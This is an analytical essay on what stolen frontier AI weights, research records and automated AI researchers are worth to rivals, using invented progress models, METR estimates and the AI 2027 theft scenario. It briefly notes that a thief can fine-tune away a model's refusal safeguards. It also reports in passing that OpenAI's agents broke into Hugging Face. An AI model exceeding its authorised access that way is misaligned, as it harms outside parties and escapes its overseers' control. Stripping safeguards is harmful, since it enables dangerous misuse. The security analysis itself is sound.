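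In his case, too, hiring and theft went together. A recruit who brings documents is worth more to a new employer, and to investors, than one who brings only skill. The first upload came about three weeks before the first of Rongshu's emails in the indictment, although prosecutors also said that the thefts began while the company was trying to recruit him. Either way, he could have taken his experience elsewhere lawfully, so the lack of a lawful route was not why he stole. xAI similarly alleges in its lawsuits that engineers who moved freely between companies took files with them.

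The motive of the hacker who broke into OpenAI is unknown. The LLaMA leak was more plausibly a response to restricted access, because Meta had limited the model to approved researchers and the leak opened it to everyone. But the person who posted it gave up any private advantage, so the leak is weak evidence of what a rival trying to catch up would do.

The clearest recent example of rivals losing a way to catch up is the effort by OpenAI and Anthropic to block distillation. When they shut Moonshot out, it reportedly turned to models from Google and Meta, whose answers it could still collect. One would expect this while some capable models remain easy to query. The leading labs have not yet all closed their best models to outsiders, which would be a harder test of the theory that rivals steal weights when they can no longer catch up lawfully.

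## What are product weights and research outputs worth to a thief?

A lab already sells access to its product models, so stealing the weights gives a thief only what an ordinary customer can't get. Research outputs are not for sale, and their value depends much more on who steals them.

### What a customer account doesn't give

A lab can log its customers' questions, refuse some of them and close accounts, but it has no such control over a stolen copy. A foreign military might value escaping that control more than saving money. If it rented a model to sort intelligence or plan operations, the lab could learn what the military was working on from its questions, and could cut off its access in a crisis.

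A thief can also remove the model's safeguards. Labs train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the model further on examples in which it complies. Sella Nevo, a co-author of RAND's 2024 study, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that one lesson of the LLaMA leak was that such safeguards don't work once the weights are out (Rodriguez and Harris, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, 2024).

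Distillation would become easier too, because the thief could read the model's full reasoning and record the probability of every possible next token, which customers normally can't do. Generating the 100 billion tokens that MiniMax may have collected from Claude would cost less than $500,000 at RAND's 2024 estimate of running costs, though a current model may cost more to run.

Stolen weights are especially useful for skills the lab keeps from most customers, such as the ability of Anthropic's Mythos to find software flaws by itself. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing suggests AI found many of them, though the count alone can't prove it. A thief who had the model in March could have searched for the same flaws and used them in attacks.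 Each repair since then would have made the stolen copy slightly less useful.

### Why the weights are hard to sell

A thief would find it difficult to make money from a released model. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a post he describes as hastily written, that a state such as Russia could sell access to a stolen model online but lacks the chips and scale to undercut OpenAI. An unreleased model might attract customers at first, but Banerjee expects that the lab would then release its own best model and win them back.

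If the thief offered the stolen model as a public service, the lab could also prove the theft. Banerjee suggests training a model to respond in a distinctive way to a secret phrase. If a suspicious new service appeared, the lab could enter the phrase and check for that response. The test doesn't work on a copy that a state runs privately, because the lab can't query it.

A thief could also sell the weights secretly to a government. Banerjee thinks a buyer might pay more than $100 million, but he doubts the weights are worth much when open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. On RAND's scale, $100 million would cover ten OC4 operations at the maximum budget, but only a tenth of the largest OC5 operation. That price could tempt a criminal group that already has a buyer, but the states best able to steal the newest weights have little need for the money.

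The cost of training a model is also a poor guide to what its weights are worth to a thief. Nevo pointed out that a thief avoids spending at least hundreds of millions of dollars, but the thief saves that money only if they would otherwise have trained a similar model. A government that would otherwise have used a free model gains only the difference in quality between that model and the stolen one.

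### How quickly a model ages

Even that difference doesn't last long. Epoch AI measured how long each leading model stayed at the top of its Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models took the lead between then and June 2026, and the median one held it for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led for 98 days and GPT-5 for 61. Epoch AI counted any higher score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, so a stricter rule would lengthen several of these leads.

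Many thieves would care less about having the best model than about how long it stayed better than the free ones. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 overtook GPT-5 about eight months after GPT-5's release. Someone who stole GPT-5 on its release day would have had the world's best model for two months, and a better model than any free one for about eight months.

The average lag in early 2026 was shorter, at four months, or six on Epoch AI's stricter test. If a thief needs three months after a model's release to steal the file and get it running, only one to three months of advantage remain. A thief with a working copy three months before release would have an advantage of seven to nine months.

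Prices also fall quickly. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price per token of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions had fallen 40-fold a year. Across six tests, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, though the steepest drops were recent and may not continue. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower range of 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites an estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of maths problems but only 3.2-fold on a harder set.

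Suppose answers of a given quality cost $40 per million tokens when the thief takes the model. A year later they would cost $1 at Epoch AI's rate for GPT-4, or $4 to $8 at the slower rates. The stolen model stays the same size, so running it gets cheaper only as chips and software improve. The thief may soon be better off switching to a newer model that anyone can rent or download. According to Epoch AI, the best open models that fit on a home computer's graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less.

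However, newer models often write many more tokens before they answer, so a lower price per token doesn't guarantee cheaper work. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) examines the price of a completed task but doesn't establish whether it has risen or fallen since April 2025. The data were thin, and about two-thirds of the observations relied on token counts from a later date. A stolen model therefore probably loses its value quickly for simple questions, but it is unclear whether the same is true for long tasks.

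### Dangerous uses

When Luisa Rodriguez, the podcast's host, asked Nevo whether stolen weights lose value as they age, he said it depends on what the thief wants. Age matters in economic competition between countries, though he thought a theft could still put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. He worried most about someone using a model to do something terrible, such as developing a biological weapon. A model that could help with that would be just as dangerous after its maker released a better one.

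"Years" seems too long for a released model in 2026, given how close behind open models are. Nevo's argument about misuse is stronger, but open models weaken it too. If an open model gains the same dangerous ability six months after the theft, anyone can download it and remove its safeguards, so the theft brings the danger forward by six months. That could still be very harmful if defenders needed the time to fix software or prepare for an outbreak.

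Banerjee also counts misuse among the real reasons to steal weights, so he and Nevo disagree less than it may seem. A theft can endanger many people even if it earns the thief very little.

Banerjee adds that an attacker might get only one good chance, because a lab would probably tighten its security after discovering a theft. He would not be surprised, however, if there were many chances. A spy who expected only one would have a reason to wait for something more valuable than the released model, such as an unreleased model that speeds up research.

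### What a stolen method gives

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a weights file gives a thief "immediate, deployable capability", while an algorithmic insight gives a "generative advantage" because the thief can use it in several generations of its own models and adapt it to its equipment. They therefore consider some insights more valuable in certain respects than any single model.

Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the version that made language models follow instructions, a developer first trains the model on good answers. People then compare pairs of its answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to train the first model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

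The value of this technique to a thief would have depended on when they stole it. Researchers published the core idea in June 2017, and OpenAI described the full method for language models in March 2022. A thief who learned the idea early in 2017 would have had no language model good enough to benefit much from it. One who got the working method early in 2021 would have had about a year's head start.

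A stolen method is worth more the longer it stays secret from other developers. As an invented example, suppose a thief needs three months to train its first model with the method and finishes another every six months after that. If other developers take 18 months to work the method out, the thief can use it in three models before they do. If they take two months or less, the thief gains nothing from the theft, because its first model is still in training.

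Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. They also distinguish methods that outsiders can spot from those that leave no obvious trace in the product. Rivals can see that a model reasons before it answers and try to build a similar one, but may never notice a subtle training trick. Stealing a method therefore helps a rival most when the method is invisible from outside and hard to invent independently.

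The thief also needs the means to use the method. A method that gives the same result with a third less computing power would save $300 million for a developer with a $900 million training budget, but only $300,000 for a university group that spends $900,000.

Some methods need far fewer resources. A small team can fine-tune an open-weight model, write better instructions for it or connect it to software tools without paying for a large training run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think these techniques may deserve special attention because they could help small groups or individuals get more out of public models, including in dangerous fields.

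DeepSeek is an example of how far good methods can make up for a shortage of chips. Its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several tests, reportedly after training with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. But the company's figure of $5.6 million covers only V3's final training run, not earlier research and experiments. Analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Better methods helped DeepSeek get more from its chips, but it still needed a lot of them.

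### Aschenbrenner's warning about secrets

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that labs' research secrets needed the strongest security years before their weights did. Stealing GPT-4 without the methods behind it would do little for China, he wrote, but labs were already inventing the methods for much more powerful models. He thought these secrets could help as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. He expected American labs to be years ahead if they protected the secrets, and predicted that they would otherwise leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

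He was right about GPT-4. By the end of 2024 anyone could download DeepSeek-V3, which scores higher on Epoch AI's index than GPT-4's successor, GPT-4o. He also listed reinforcement learning among the likely next breakthroughs, a few months before OpenAI used it to train o1. But rivals produced their own reasoning models within months, without any known theft, so the secret was valuable only briefly.

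His estimate of 10 to 100 times more computing power depends on a very long lead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a lead of *m* months in methods is equivalent to having 2^(*m*/8) times the computing power.

| Lead in methods | Equivalent increase in computing power |
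|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 times |
| 1 year | 2.8 times |
| 2 years | 8 times |
| 2 years 3 months | 10 times |
| 4 years 5 months | 100 times |

Aschenbrenner's range therefore implies a lead of more than two years, while open models trailed closed ones by about four months in early 2026. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the four-month lag depends on computing power as well as methods. Chinese followers have much less computing power, so their methods may be less than four months behind the leaders'. On the other hand, distillation may be hiding a larger gap. A single breakthrough can also be worth far more than an average month of progress. Even so, no public evidence suggests that American labs have built the lead Aschenbrenner expected.

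The prediction about leaks is harder to judge. The 24 months ended in mid-2026 without any public confirmation that China had stolen a key breakthrough, but states rarely reveal such thefts. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, assumed that China was already downloading all American AI research every night. The Chinese developers' heavy use of distillation doesn't rule this out, because even with a stolen recipe they would be short of chips, and distillation saves computing power.

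Aschenbrenner's ranking of secrets above weights made sense in 2024, when a stolen product model aged quickly and a stolen method could still improve several later models. But he expected weights to become critical once models could automate AI research, and labs now use their models to do part of that research. A lab can no longer justify delaying protection of its weights by arguing that only its secrets matter for now.

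### Research records as a target

Research records can already be valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an imaginary lab where an employee pastes a complete training recipe into a chat channel that dozens of coworkers can see. The recipe would save a rival hundreds of millions of dollars in computing costs, and a spy could get it by breaking into any one of those coworkers' accounts. The real breach at OpenAI also exposed discussions among staff.

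Automation could put much more of a lab's knowledge into files. An AI agent starts with its weights and whatever instructions and documents people give it, so staff who want useful work from agents have to write down things they might otherwise have told a new colleague in person. The agents then add their own code, results and notes on what to try next.

These records would include the failures, which papers often leave out. If 40 attempts to stabilise a training run fail before one works, a rival who steals the full record rather than just the final recipe also learns which 40 ideas to avoid and perhaps why they failed. That would help when its own equipment needs different settings.

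Some of this knowledge could end up in the weights too. A lab that wants a model to help with its research has good reason to train it on internal documents and earlier experiments. Banerjee thinks stolen weights normally reveal little beyond a model's architecture, but that a thief could extract secrets from a model trained on such material by asking it questions. A reader objected that current models can't explain all the methods used to train them, and doubted that labs include those methods in the training data. Even if labs did, the model might reproduce the methods inaccurately, so the thief would have to test its answers.

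Files have some advantages over people as a source of secrets. A thief can copy them without recruiting anyone and search them again when a new problem comes up. The Stasi needed human evaluators to sort the material it stole, but a modern thief could use its own AI models to read millions of pages, pick out the promising experiments and explain them to its engineers. So it might need less expertise than East German industry did.

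The full records would be hard to move unnoticed. If each of the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform wrote a million tokens a day, which is a guess, they would produce about 120 gigabytes of text daily and more than a terabyte in nine days. But a monthly summary of what worked might fill only a few pages, which a spy could photograph. Agents could write such summaries routinely to help one another.

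Much of the raw record would be of little use to a rival because it would cover routine steps and solutions to problems with the lab's own chips and software. It would also become outdated faster as research sped up. If agents doubled the pace of research, a recipe that would have stayed ahead for a year might stay ahead for only six months. The thief would have to keep stealing new records unless it could also steal the model producing them.

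## Is a stolen automated researcher worth more?

Other developers' models soon overtake a stolen product model, but the progress a thief makes with a stolen automated researcher can outlast the stolen copy. The thief's gain depends on the research boost (*b*), the usable share (*s*), and what it could have stolen or bought instead.

### The case for stealing an internal model

Banerjee doubts that a released model is worth much to a thief, but makes an exception for an unreleased one that speeds up AI research. In his example, a future OpenAI model makes the company's research five times as fast (*b* = 4). A lagging country that stole the model could get the same speedup, which he thinks would make it much easier to leapfrog its rivals. This thief gets all of the boost (*s* = 1). A thief that got half of it (*s* = 0.5) would work three times as fast as before.

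*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, argues that the theft of internal models is a greater risk to the United States than that of public ones. Some internal models are future products still in testing, while others help the lab with its research. The essay warns that a stolen research model could help Chinese developers build their next generation of models and reach lasting parity with America. They could also distil it into smaller models that need fewer chips. It adds that American officials might learn of a powerful internal model only after China had taken it.

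METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, gives some evidence of what labs keep in-house. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had at least three models that finished training between July and October but were unreleased, so a thief who took only its released models would have missed them. Its staff felt much more productive with the best of the unreleased models.

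### A year after the theft

An example with invented numbers shows how stolen speed compares with other stolen goods. A month of progress here means what a lab would achieve in one month without an automated researcher. The leading lab starts 6 months of progress ahead of its rival. Its automated researcher adds 2 months of progress to each month (the boost, *b* = 2), so the lab makes 3 months of progress every month, while the rival makes 1. If the rival steals the researcher and can use half of the boost (*s* = 0.5), it makes 2.

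After a year the leader reaches 6 + 12 × 3 = 42. A rival that steals nothing reaches 12, so the gap grows from 6 to 30.

Stealing product weights doesn't change that result. The thief starts the year with a model at the leader's current level, 6, and may find many uses for it, but the theft doesn't speed up its research. By month 6 its own models are as good as the stolen one, and it still ends the year at 12.

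A thief that copies the leader's research outputs once gains 6 months of progress immediately. It still makes only 1 month of progress a month, so after 12 months it has made 18 months of progress. A thief that steals the automated researcher instead starts from 0 but makes 2 months of progress a month, and ends at 24. A thief that steals both ends at 30.

A spy who keeps sending new research outputs helps the thief most. If the outputs arrive two months late, the thief always knows what the leader knew two months earlier. At the end of the year, the thief has 6 + 10 × 3 = 36, which is 6 less than the leader.

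| What the thief takes | Thief's progress after 12 months | Gap in months of unaided work | Time since the leader was at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 30 | 10 months |
| Product weights | 12 | 30 | 10 months |
| One copy of research outputs | 18 | 24 | 8 months |
| Automated researcher | 24 | 18 | 6 months |
| Researcher and one copy of outputs | 30 | 12 | 4 months |
| Steady feed of outputs, two months old | 36 | 6 | 2 months |

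The steady feed does so well partly because the example assumes that the thief can put three months' worth of new methods into practice every month, with fewer chips than the leader, and that the spy avoids being caught all year. The age of the outputs also matters a great deal. If they arrived six months late, the gap would be 18, the same as with the stolen researcher.

With a stolen automated researcher, the thief falls behind more slowly, but the theft alone can't close the gap. After *T* months, the gap is 6 + *Tb*(1 − *s*). Even a thief that could use the whole boost (*s* = 1) would only match the leader's speed and stay 6 months behind. This weakens both Banerjee's talk of leapfrogging and the Cipher Brief's warning about parity. A country could use the stolen model to overtake other followers, but to overtake the leader it would also need something like the leader's research outputs,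 more chips than the leader, or a leader that stopped using its own model.

There is some precedent for that last possibility, although in the example the leader would have to work without its automated researcher for nine of the twelve months before the thief drew level. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August it also restricted work on its new Astra model. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but OpenAI offset about 85% of the fall by giving more to other models. A lab that stops using its best automated researcher will probably keep using the next best, so it is unlikely to drop back to its unaided speed.

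### When speed beats a head start

Over *T* months, the stolen researcher adds *T* × *b* × *s* months of progress to what the thief would have achieved anyway. One copy of the research outputs adds the leader's initial lead, once. The researcher is therefore worth more if

*T* × *b* × *s* > initial lead.

With a 6-month lead, a 12-month horizon and *s* = 0.5, the stolen researcher is worth more if *b* is greater than 1, meaning it more than doubles the leader's speed. The threshold falls to 0.5 if the rival is only 3 months behind and rises to 2 if it is a year behind. A close rival has little to learn from the leader's past work, so it should care more about speed.

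The rule assumes that the thief can't use the research outputs to build its own automated researcher, but a capable thief would certainly try. Suppose this takes three months. The thief gains 6 months of progress from the outputs, makes 3 more while it builds, and makes 18 in the remaining nine months. That totals 27 months of progress, compared with 24 if it had stolen the researcher. The stolen researcher is worth more if building one takes more than six months. When the thief can build a comparable researcher, the time needed to do so replaces *T* in the rule.

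A rival that steals nothing may eventually build its own researcher. If it can do so as soon as it reaches the leader's starting level, in month 6, it ends the year at 18, not 12. The theft then adds 6 months of progress instead of 12. So a stolen researcher goes out of date as well, although the thief keeps the progress the researcher has already made.

### How large is the boost today?

METR estimated the boost by measuring how fast Anthropic's models improve. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks at the company, studied results for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's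 *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's own wider range of 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of that acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, and is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause it. If AI sped up everything that makes models better, *b* would be 80% of the extra 0.9, or roughly 0.7. Over a year, the stolen researcher would then be worth less than one copy of research outputs.

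But labs also improve their models by using more chips, and an automated researcher doesn't make chips arrive faster. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), assumes that better algorithms account for about half of all progress and computing power for the rest. If that split is roughly correct, research must have sped up by about 1.4 to raise the overall pace by 0.7. The example counts research progress, so 1.4 is then the better figure to use, and it makes the researcher worth more than the outputs.

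The table shows how long a thief would need to run the researcher before it was worth more than one copy of the outputs, assuming a 6-month lead and *s* = 0.5.

| Basis for the boost | *b* | Months until the researcher is worth more (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Early research model in *AI 2027* | 0.5 | 24 |
| METR's estimate, if AI speeds up all progress | 0.7 | 17 |
| METR's estimate, if AI speeds up only research | 1.4 | 9 |
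| Example above | 2 | 6 |
| Banerjee's example | 4 | 3 |

The evidence is too uncertain to choose firmly between the two readings. According to Lorica, the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other labs' models. The index consists mostly of tasks with clear answers, which may exaggerate the improvement on harder work. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. But Anthropic's staff already had some AI help before October 2025, so the boost over unaided research is probably a little larger than these estimates.

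Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could "accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic apparently thinks that even a description of how its research sped up would help rivals, which is some evidence that research outputs are valuable. In January 2026, before METR's visit, CSET had complained that knowledge of AI's role in AI research depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosure by companies.

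#### Why busy agents don't mean fast research

Other, more dramatic figures from inside the labs mostly measure activity. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. Earlier, in a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

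The same review criticised Anthropic's case for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before it automated all of it. A thief with capable people of its own could therefore benefit from stealing a system that still needs people to work with it.

Anthropic's automation index measures who does the research work, not how fast it goes. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, nevertheless called it the clearest indication yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

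If the 26% of work that Claude "leads" took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would take 74% as long. It would then be about 1.35 times as fast, and *b* would be 0.35. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also does large parts of most of the remaining work. Raj puts the share of work in which AI at least "collaborates" at more than 90%. The figure could also be lower, because supervising the agents takes time.

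Supervision has become a serious constraint. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an Anthropic study in which agents worked six times as many hours as the employees who directed them. Yet the agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to answer a question, make a decision or approve something. Setting up and supervising AI systems took up 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn.

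OpenAI's results are similarly mixed. By mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work, and staff were running more experiments per person than at any time since records began in January 2025. But OpenAI also had much more computing power, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. Agents spent only a tiny part of their output on high-level planning, and people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because the parts of research that are hardest to automate become the bottleneck.

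Tests by outsiders don't give a value for *b* either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours on METR's tasks, near the upper limit of what METR could measure. It also reports that models' success at reproducing a published paper's results from the materials behind it rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. Both results show that models can do more of the work, but, as Anthropic acknowledges, public benchmarks can't show how much this speeds up a lab's AI development.

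#### A rising estimate

Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research rose quickly during 2026. In July Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and engineers, and did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Zvi traces the later figures in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post about recursive self-improvement (AI that builds its own successor). In its documentation for Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated that progress had become at least 1.5 times as fast. The figure for Haiku 5.5 was about 1.7, and METR's estimate, which included newer unreleased models, was 1.9.

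Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote about the report as a reader, thought that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR found no major bottleneck to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about this several times during the visit and had little confidence in the conclusion. If *b* keeps rising, it will soon pass 1 on either reading of METR's estimate.

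Zvi also points out that the acceleration is hard to see in public models. From those alone, one could argue that there was a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos and no lasting change of pace. A rival without a spy inside the leading company would therefore underestimate what the leader has.

### Could a rival buy the same help?

Theft adds much less if the lab already sells a model that speeds up research almost as much as its internal researcher does. If *a* is the boost from the best model the rival can lawfully use, stealing the internal researcher adds *T*(*b* − *a*)*s*, because the rival would have had part of the boost anyway.

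If we keep the earlier numbers, with *b* = 2, and a model on sale offers *a* = 1.5, the rival reaches 21 after a year without stealing anything. With the stolen researcher it reaches 24, so the theft adds only 3 months of progress. One copy of the research outputs would still add 6 months.

There is some support for the objection that a rival could buy access to a model instead of stealing its weights. According to Anthropic's July assessment, Opus 5, which the company sells, had AI research abilities comparable to those of Mythos 5, a more restricted model. Price is no great obstacle to a large company. The median OpenAI researcher, ranked by use, used more than $600 of agent work a day at customer prices. A developer that bought the same amount for each of 500 researchers would pay about $75 million over 250 working days, although heavier users would raise the total. A purchased model also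 runs on the seller's chips, which helps a rival that has few of its own.

However, the latest internal models may be much better than the ones on sale. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's employees reported a productivity gain with the best internal model that was about twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The answers came from the same weak Slack polls, and the work may have changed in the meantime, so the doubling is only a hint that *b* is well above *a*.

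Labs can also sell access to a model while limiting what it will help with. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, the general-use version of the model behind Mythos 5, describes safeguards on using Fable 5 to develop leading language models. One of them switches the user to an Opus model. How much this holds back a rival depends on how good that Opus model is. A stolen copy would not have this safeguard, or the thief could remove it.

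Delay may matter as much as quality. If a lab starts to sell its automated researcher three months after first using it, theft gives the rival access three months earlier. With *b* = 2 and *s* = 0.5, and if the rival has no good substitute in the meantime, this earlier access is worth three months of progress. The benefit repeats only if the thief can steal each new version.

The objection is strongest while labs sell their best models to everyone, so theft becomes more valuable as lawful channels close. Suppose the lab stops selling research help to rivals, and a rival's best alternative, perhaps an open-weight model, offers *a* = 0.5. The rival then makes only 15 months of progress without theft, and stealing the researcher adds 9 months instead of 3. Ending sales slows the rival by 6 months but also triples what it would gain from theft.

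### The theft in *AI 2027*

The best-known account of such a theft is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in April 2025. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The scenario draws on trend forecasts and about 25 tabletop exercises, and was published as one of many possible futures.

In the scenario, OpenBrain uses a model called Agent-1 to speed up its algorithmic progress by 50% in early 2026. Its leaders realise that stealing the weights could speed up Chinese research by nearly 50% too. That assumes China could get almost the full benefit of the model, which is a high estimate for a country with about 12% of the world's AI computing power.

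By the middle of 2026, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. Chinese spies already routinely collect OpenBrain's research secrets. They think they can steal the weights too, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. China's leaders have to choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model that they may not be able to steal.

The speed model shows why they might wait. With *s* = 0.5, taking Agent-1 in mid-2026 would add about 3.5 months of progress by August 2027. The next model, Agent-2, triples OpenBrain's pace, so *b* = 2. Taking it in February 2027 would add about 6 months by the same date. Waiting is therefore better unless it lowers the chance of a successful theft by more than about 40%.

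In January 2027 OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, partly because it is dangerous and partly because the company wants to concentrate on research, so DeepCent can't buy or distil it. China has waited to steal a model, and in February its spies and hackers copy Agent-2's weights in less than two hours with an insider's help. An AI system that monitors network traffic detects something unusual, and the company tells the White House. The US government responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage, and adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team.

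Russia also tries to steal the model and fails. Its spies regularly obtain secrets from American AI companies, but Russia has no major AI project that could make much use of them.

By August 2027 DeepCent has adapted Agent-2 and put it to work, and is now just two months behind OpenBrain. But it still progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. Its AI systems multiply the speed of algorithmic research by 10, while OpenBrain's newer ones multiply it by 25.

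DeepCent's lag behind OpenBrain has shrunk from six months to two in a year, but this is less of a success for the spies than it sounds, because OpenBrain now gets far more done each month. At 10 to 25 times the unaided speed, OpenBrain's last two months contain roughly 20 to 50 months of unaided research, so the amount of work separating the two companies has grown.

China doesn't steal another model in the scenario, though some of its officials want to try. The authors have described this as a close decision. They reasoned that OpenBrain and the government could quickly make another theft much harder and slower, above all by limiting how much data could leave the data centres. Agent-3 was a much larger file than the stolen model, and copying it would have taken more than three months. They also thought a country only two or three months behind would gain too little to justify the effort.

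The first reason is the more convincing. Research moves so fast that a lag of two or three months represents a great deal of work, so DeepCent would have gained a lot from a newer automated researcher. But a model that took three months to copy would have been out of date when it arrived, and OpenBrain produces only three main models before December 2027, when its security becomes very good. One researcher commenting on a draft thought China would probably have stolen a later model anyway, because developers were moving towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, and thieves might be able to compress the files.

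AI may be speeding up real research sooner than it does in the *AI 2027* scenario. The pace at OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional developer, doubles only around January 2027. METR found a similar acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026, which Zvi describes as several months ahead of the scenario. If anything, the comparison understates how far ahead Anthropic is, because METR's figure covers all progress and not just algorithms. The scenario also assumes that a Chinese developer could put a stolen automated researcher to work within months, and there has been no public test of that.

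## What would a thief need to put a stolen researcher to work?

A thief who copies an automated researcher's weights still needs chips, software and people to make it useful, and must decide how far to trust a model that someone else trained. A shortage of any of these lowers the usable share, *s*.

### Chips to run the agents

Anthropic's most-used internal platform ran around 30,000 agents at once in August 2026. A thief with half the computing capacity used to run those agents could run about 15,000, and a thief with a tenth could run about 3,000. Both figures assume that the thief runs the model as efficiently as Anthropic does, which is unlikely at first.

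Spending is a rough guide to how many agents a rival could run. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax and Zhipu together spent less than a tenth as much on computing power in 2025 as Anthropic did. If either company stole the model and divided its computing power as Anthropic does, it could therefore run fewer than 3,000 agents. Another leading American lab could probably run most or all of the 30,000.

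A state can draw on more chips than any one company owns. In a May 2026 article listed in *Our latest work*, Epoch AI argued that the leading labs do not yet use most AI computing power. A government could therefore order other owners of chips on its territory to hand some over. The *AI 2027* scenario assumed that China had about 12% of the world's AI computing power. The other users would resist, since Epoch AI also found that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply.

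Chips are a bigger obstacle than money. If each agent handled a million tokens a day, which is a guess, 30,000 agents would cost at most $150,000 a day, or about $55 million a year, at RAND's 2024 estimate of running costs. A large company or a rich state could afford ten times that. But American rules limit the chips Chinese developers can buy. A thief could rent chips abroad, but would have to load the stolen file onto someone else's machines, whose owner might discover it.

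Further theft can't supply chips, but it can let a thief run more agents on the same ones. A stolen method that halved the computation needed to run the model would raise the number from 3,000 to 6,000.

### Chips for experiments

Agents with ideas for better training methods have to test them, which also takes chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

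labour^0.55 × experiment computing power^0.45

Labour includes both people and AI. If labour doubles, progress speeds up by 46%. If experiment computing power doubles as well, progress also doubles.

A lab with better agents therefore has good reason to buy more chips for their experiments. Tadepalli argues that after accounting for this, AI explains less than half of the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, not 80%. METR ruled out growth in computing power for training as a cause, but not growth in computing power for experiments. If Tadepalli is right, much of Anthropic's extra speed comes from chips, which a thief would not get by stealing the model's weights.

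The thief also has to divide its own chips between agents and experiments. The table applies the formula to a researcher that triples its owner's speed (*b* = 2), which requires about 7.4 times as much labour. The table assumes that the thief employs as many researchers as the victim and that every agent contributes equally.

| Agents the thief can run | *s* if it has spare chips for them | *s* if it gives up a quarter of its experiment chips |
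|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 15,000 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 300 | 0.02 | −0.05 |

A thief with room for only 300 agents would slow itself down by giving up a quarter of its experiments to run them.

A smaller thief can still have a high *s*. A thief with a tenth of the victim's researchers and a tenth of its agents would have as many agents per researcher as the victim. But it would be speeding up a much slower research programme, so a high *s* alone doesn't make it a dangerous rival.

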